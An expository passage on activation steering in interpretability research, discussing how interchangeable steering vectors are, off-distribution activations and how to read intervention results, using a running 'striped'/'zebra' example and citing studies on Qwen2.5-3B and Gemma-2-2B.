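Their experiments tested approximate equivalence by adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality, in two language models. On average, the trait scores of the outputs moved by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, so the vectors were roughly interchangeable for the trait being measured. But the added vectors had other effects. In Qwen2.5-3B, a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the raw scores for the next word by about as much as steering itself had.

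This limits what the researcher can conclude from a successful intervention. If adding the "striped" vector raises the "zebra" output, something in that vector affects the network's answer, but the network may not represent stripes with that exact vector. To narrow down the cause, she can test parts of the vector separately and also check other outputs, such as "tiger" and "taxi". Her original question about scores is less affected, because a score can predict the effects of a set of vectors even if other vectors would have worked equally well.

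A large change to an activation can also make it unlike any the network normally computes, so the result may reflect damage instead of ordinary behaviour. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the steered outputs at layer 20 because they were too short, repetitive or incoherent. They also excluded layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B from their main conclusions because so many of its outputs had collapsed.

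An unusual activation is harder to detect when the output still looks normal. Guo and colleagues report that nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside the directions spanned by the activations they had observed. This is weak evidence that the steered activations were unusual, because each group contained at most 11 prompts, which can span no more than 10 of an activation's hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost any vector would lie outside them. A better check is whether the steered activation's position along the "striped" vector falls within the range that real photographs produce. The researcher can also replace that position with the value from another photograph, which keeps it within the normal range, although its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

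This risk is another reason to try several strengths. An effect that appears only at strengths that also disrupt unrelated outputs is poor evidence that the network uses stripes. If there is no effect, the network may not use stripes at layer 6, or it may hold the same information in another direction that the intervention didn't change. Removing both directions at once would help distinguish these cases, if she can find the second one.
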